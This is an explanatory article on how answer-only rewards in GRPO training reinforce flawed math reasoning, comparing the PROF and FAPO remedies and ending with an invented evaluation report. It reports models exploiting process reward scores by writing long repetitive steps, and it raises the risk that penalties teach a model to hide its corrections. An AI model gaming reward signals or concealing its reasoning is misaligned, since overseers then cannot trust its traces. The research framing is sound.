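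Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the baker's problem. Three reach 52 by sound steps, one reaches it by writing "6 × 12 = 74" and then misreading 20 as 22, and four give wrong answers. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. All four right answers therefore get an advantage of 1, and training reinforces "6 × 12 = 74" as strongly as "6 × 12 = 72".

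Ye and colleagues describe the problem with a short equation. Let *a* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and *e* the chance that a flawed attempt still gets the right answer. If sound attempts always succeed, the share of right answers is

*a* + *e*(1 − *a*)

With *a* at 60% and *e* at 20%, the model is right 68% of the time. It can reach 76% by raising *a* to 70%, which means reasoning better, or by raising *e* to 40%, which means reaching right answers from flawed reasoning more often. The reward is the same in both cases. Some of the gain from raising *e* may be real repair, since the equation doesn't separate traces that correct their flaws from traces that don't.

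### Filtering out flawed solutions

The obvious remedy is to add scores from a process reward model to the reward, but models learn to exploit those scores. When Ye and colleagues tried it, the model wrote long, repetitive steps that raised its average step score, and its accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. Their alternative, the Process Consistency Filter (PROF), uses step scores only to choose which attempts the model trains on:

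1. The model makes more attempts than it will train on, for example 16 where training will use 8.
2. A program checks the answers and divides the attempts into right and wrong.
3. A process reward model scores every step, and PROF averages the scores for each attempt. It also subtracts a penalty from attempts with only one step or far too many.
4. PROF decides how many attempts to keep from each group, making the numbers as equal as possible.
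5. Among the right answers, it keeps those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, one version keeps a random selection and the other uses the scores to drop attempts whose steps look sound.
6. The model trains on the remaining attempts with the usual reward for the answer.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Answer reward only | Step scores added to reward | PROF, scores filter right answers only | PROF, scores filter both groups |
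|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The version that filters only right answers beat ordinary GRPO by 0.7 to 3.0 points across all three models. PROF has to generate and score extra attempts, but it still led by almost 2 points on the 7-billion-parameter model when Ye and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation.

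The filter is fairly weak. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half had been discarded at random. This would reduce the share of flawed solutions among the correct answers from 26.3% to about 18%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% of the trained PROF model's correct answers and 8% of the trained GRPO model's, a small difference for an automatic judge to measure.

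### Penalizing flawed solutions

Ding and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), gives 1 for a right answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a right answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find the first error in a solution and use it to identify right answers with flawed reasoning.

Because GRPO compares each attempt with the group average, a reward of 0 for flawed but correct solutions encourages them when wrong solutions outnumber sound ones and discourages them when the reverse is true. Suppose sound solutions receive 1 and wrong ones −1. Early in training, a group of eight may contain one sound solution, two flawed but correct ones and five wrong ones. The average reward is −0.5, so the flawed solutions are above average and become more likely. Later, the group may contain five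 sound solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong one. The average is now 0.5, so the same reward makes the flawed solutions less likely.

They designed it this way because flawed solutions seemed useful early on. In a preliminary run, treating them as wrong from the start gave better final results but slowed early progress, presumably because a weak model produces few sound solutions to learn from.

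| Qwen2.5-32B | Accuracy, answer reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed right answers, answer reward | Flawed right answers, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

Accuracy also rose from 28.6% to 33.6% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although the training problems were all mathematical. Training took less than 20% longer.

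The accuracy gains are better evidence than the drop in flawed solutions. Qwen3-32B measured that drop and also labelled the data for the model that imposed the penalties, so FAPO may have partly taught the model to avoid whatever Qwen3-32B marks as flawed. People found flaws in 15 of 60 correct answers from the ordinary model and 9 of 60 from the FAPO model, but a difference of six could be due to chance. Little changed on GPQA, where flawed but correct answers were most common.

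### Rewarding only answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues argue that a reward for answers already favours sound reasoning. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed attempt, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. They prove that, for a large group of attempts, the average advantage is

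- sound attempts: (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ
- flawed attempts: −*p*(α − β) / σ

As long as α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training should make sound reasoning more common.

Training can suppress flawed attempts overall while still reinforcing the flawed steps in those that reach the right answer. Suppose 40% of attempts are sound, and sound attempts succeed 90% of the time while flawed ones succeed 20% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.48. Flawed attempts average only 0.20, so training suppresses them overall, but it still reinforces the 20% that succeed because their reward of 1 is above average.

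The proof treats all flawed attempts as one group, so the result can fail for a particular kind of flaw. If the shortcut of trying a few examples gives the right answer 70% of the time, it earns more than the average reward of 0.48, and training will make it more common until the model's success rate on such questions passes 70%. Answer rewards should therefore remove unreliable flaws sooner than reliable shortcuts.

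The experiments broadly support Wen and colleagues' finding that sound reasoning became more common from early in training and carried over to new questions, though the judge behind their CoT-Pass@K results has since proved unreliable. In Ye and colleagues' data, Claude flagged flawed reasoning in 26.3% of correct answers before training and in 8% after ordinary GRPO. These two figures may come from different problems and versions of Claude, but the drop between them is much larger than the further 2-point drop with PROF.

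Uesato and colleagues have stronger evidence because people graded the steps. They trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels only 77%. The reward model had apparently learned to recognize good steps. Training a language model against it, instead of against the answers, lowered the trace error rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that the result may not carry over to subjects where bad steps lead to right answers more often than in mathematics.

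Ding and colleagues report that during ordinary training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose while the share of right answers with flaws stayed at around 30%. Sound solutions therefore became more common overall, so this result only appears to contradict the previous one. However, a right answer was no more likely to be sound than before. If accuracy rose from 40% to 70%, for example, sound solutions would go from 28% of all attempts to 49%, but would still make up only 70% of right answers.

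### Why punishing every flawed step can punish repair

FAPO counts a right answer as flawed if any step before it is invalid. Read literally, that definition includes the baker trace that corrects itself with "Wait, 6 × 12 is 72, not 74". This trace would get a reward of 0, the same as a trace in which a second mistake cancels the first. Once sound solutions are common, training would make both kinds of trace less likely.

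Ding and colleagues accept this for self-correction that depends on long solutions. They consider such self-correction useful early in training but less desirable once the model can solve the problem directly, and their model's solutions became shorter as its accuracy rose. That is reasonable if the model stops making the errors. However, the training problems may become easy while the problems people later give the model remain hard. A model that no longer routinely checks its work would then still make mistakes and correct fewer of them.

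A penalty may also teach a model to leave out uncertain steps. In another experiment, Ding and colleagues based the reward on the share of steps before the first detected error. The model began to write only the steps it was very confident about, and its progress stalled. A similar reward could lead a model to correct errors without writing the corrections down, which would make the traces look cleaner and the errors harder to find.

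Labels based on later success aren't a good solution either. They overlook errors that the model later corrects and, as Xie and colleagues point out, can give a correct step a low score because the model fails later. A better scheme would mark "6 × 12 = 74" as wrong and the sentence that corrects it as right, then penalize the whole solution only if the error is never corrected and the answer depends on it.

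Developers can check whether a penalty weakens a model's ability to recover from errors by planting the same errors before and after training. If the model makes fewer errors of its own and still recovers from as many of the planted ones, the penalty has done no visible harm. If it recovers from fewer, training may have raised accuracy on familiar problems while making the model worse at correcting errors.

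### A report for one model

The figures below are for an invented text-only model that answered 1,000 four-option questions once each. The judge did not see the answer key. It marked a failure in 300 traces, 90 of which had correct answers, and people then read all 90. Ranges are 95% intervals.

| Measure | Result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 780 of 1,000, 78% | 75% to 81% |
| Traces with a marked failure | 300 of 1,000, 30% | 27% to 33% |
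| Recovery Rate, as marked | 90 of 300, 30% | 25% to 35% |
| Chance baseline | 25% | |
| **Recovery by failure mode** (a trace can have several) | | |
| Logical failure | 60 of 240, 25% | 20% to 31% |
| Shortcut | 44 of 110, 40% | 31% to 49% |
| Post-hoc rationalization | 28 of 70, 40% | 29% to 52% |
| Factual error | 9 of 90, 10% | 5% to 18% |
| Context misread | 6 of 40, 15% | 7% to 29% |
| Knowledge gap | 3 of 30, 10% | 3% to 26% |
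| **Judge error** | | |
| Marked right-answer traces that were sound | 18 of 90 | All checked |
| Unmarked right-answer traces that were flawed | 4 of 230 sampled, so about 12 of 690 | 5 to 30 |
| Unmarked wrong-answer traces that were flawed | 6 of 10 | All checked |
| Recovery Rate, corrected | About 84 of 300, 28% | 22% to 34% |
| **What happened in the 282 marked traces that were really flawed** | | |
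| Explicit repair | 18, 6% | 4% to 10% |
| Silent repair | 14, 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Abandoned approach | 10, 4% | 2% to 6% |
| Lucky guess or cancelled error | 24, 9% | 6% to 12% |
| Error that could not affect the answer | 6, 2% | 1% to 5% |
| Wrong answer | 210, 74% | 69% to 79% |

The 282 traces consist of 210 with wrong answers, whose marks the example assumes are correct, and 72 with right answers in which people confirmed a flaw. The corrected rate also counts the flawed traces that the judge missed. Its range allows for the limited number of questions and the small sample of unmarked traces.

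A developer who published only this model's Recovery Rate of 30% would overstate how often it recovers from its failures. Explicit and silent repairs make up 32 of the 282 confirmed flawed traces, or 11%, with a range of 8% to 16%. Lucky guesses and cancelled errors account for a third of the confirmed recoveries, and the 30% rate is barely distinguishable from blind guessing among four options.
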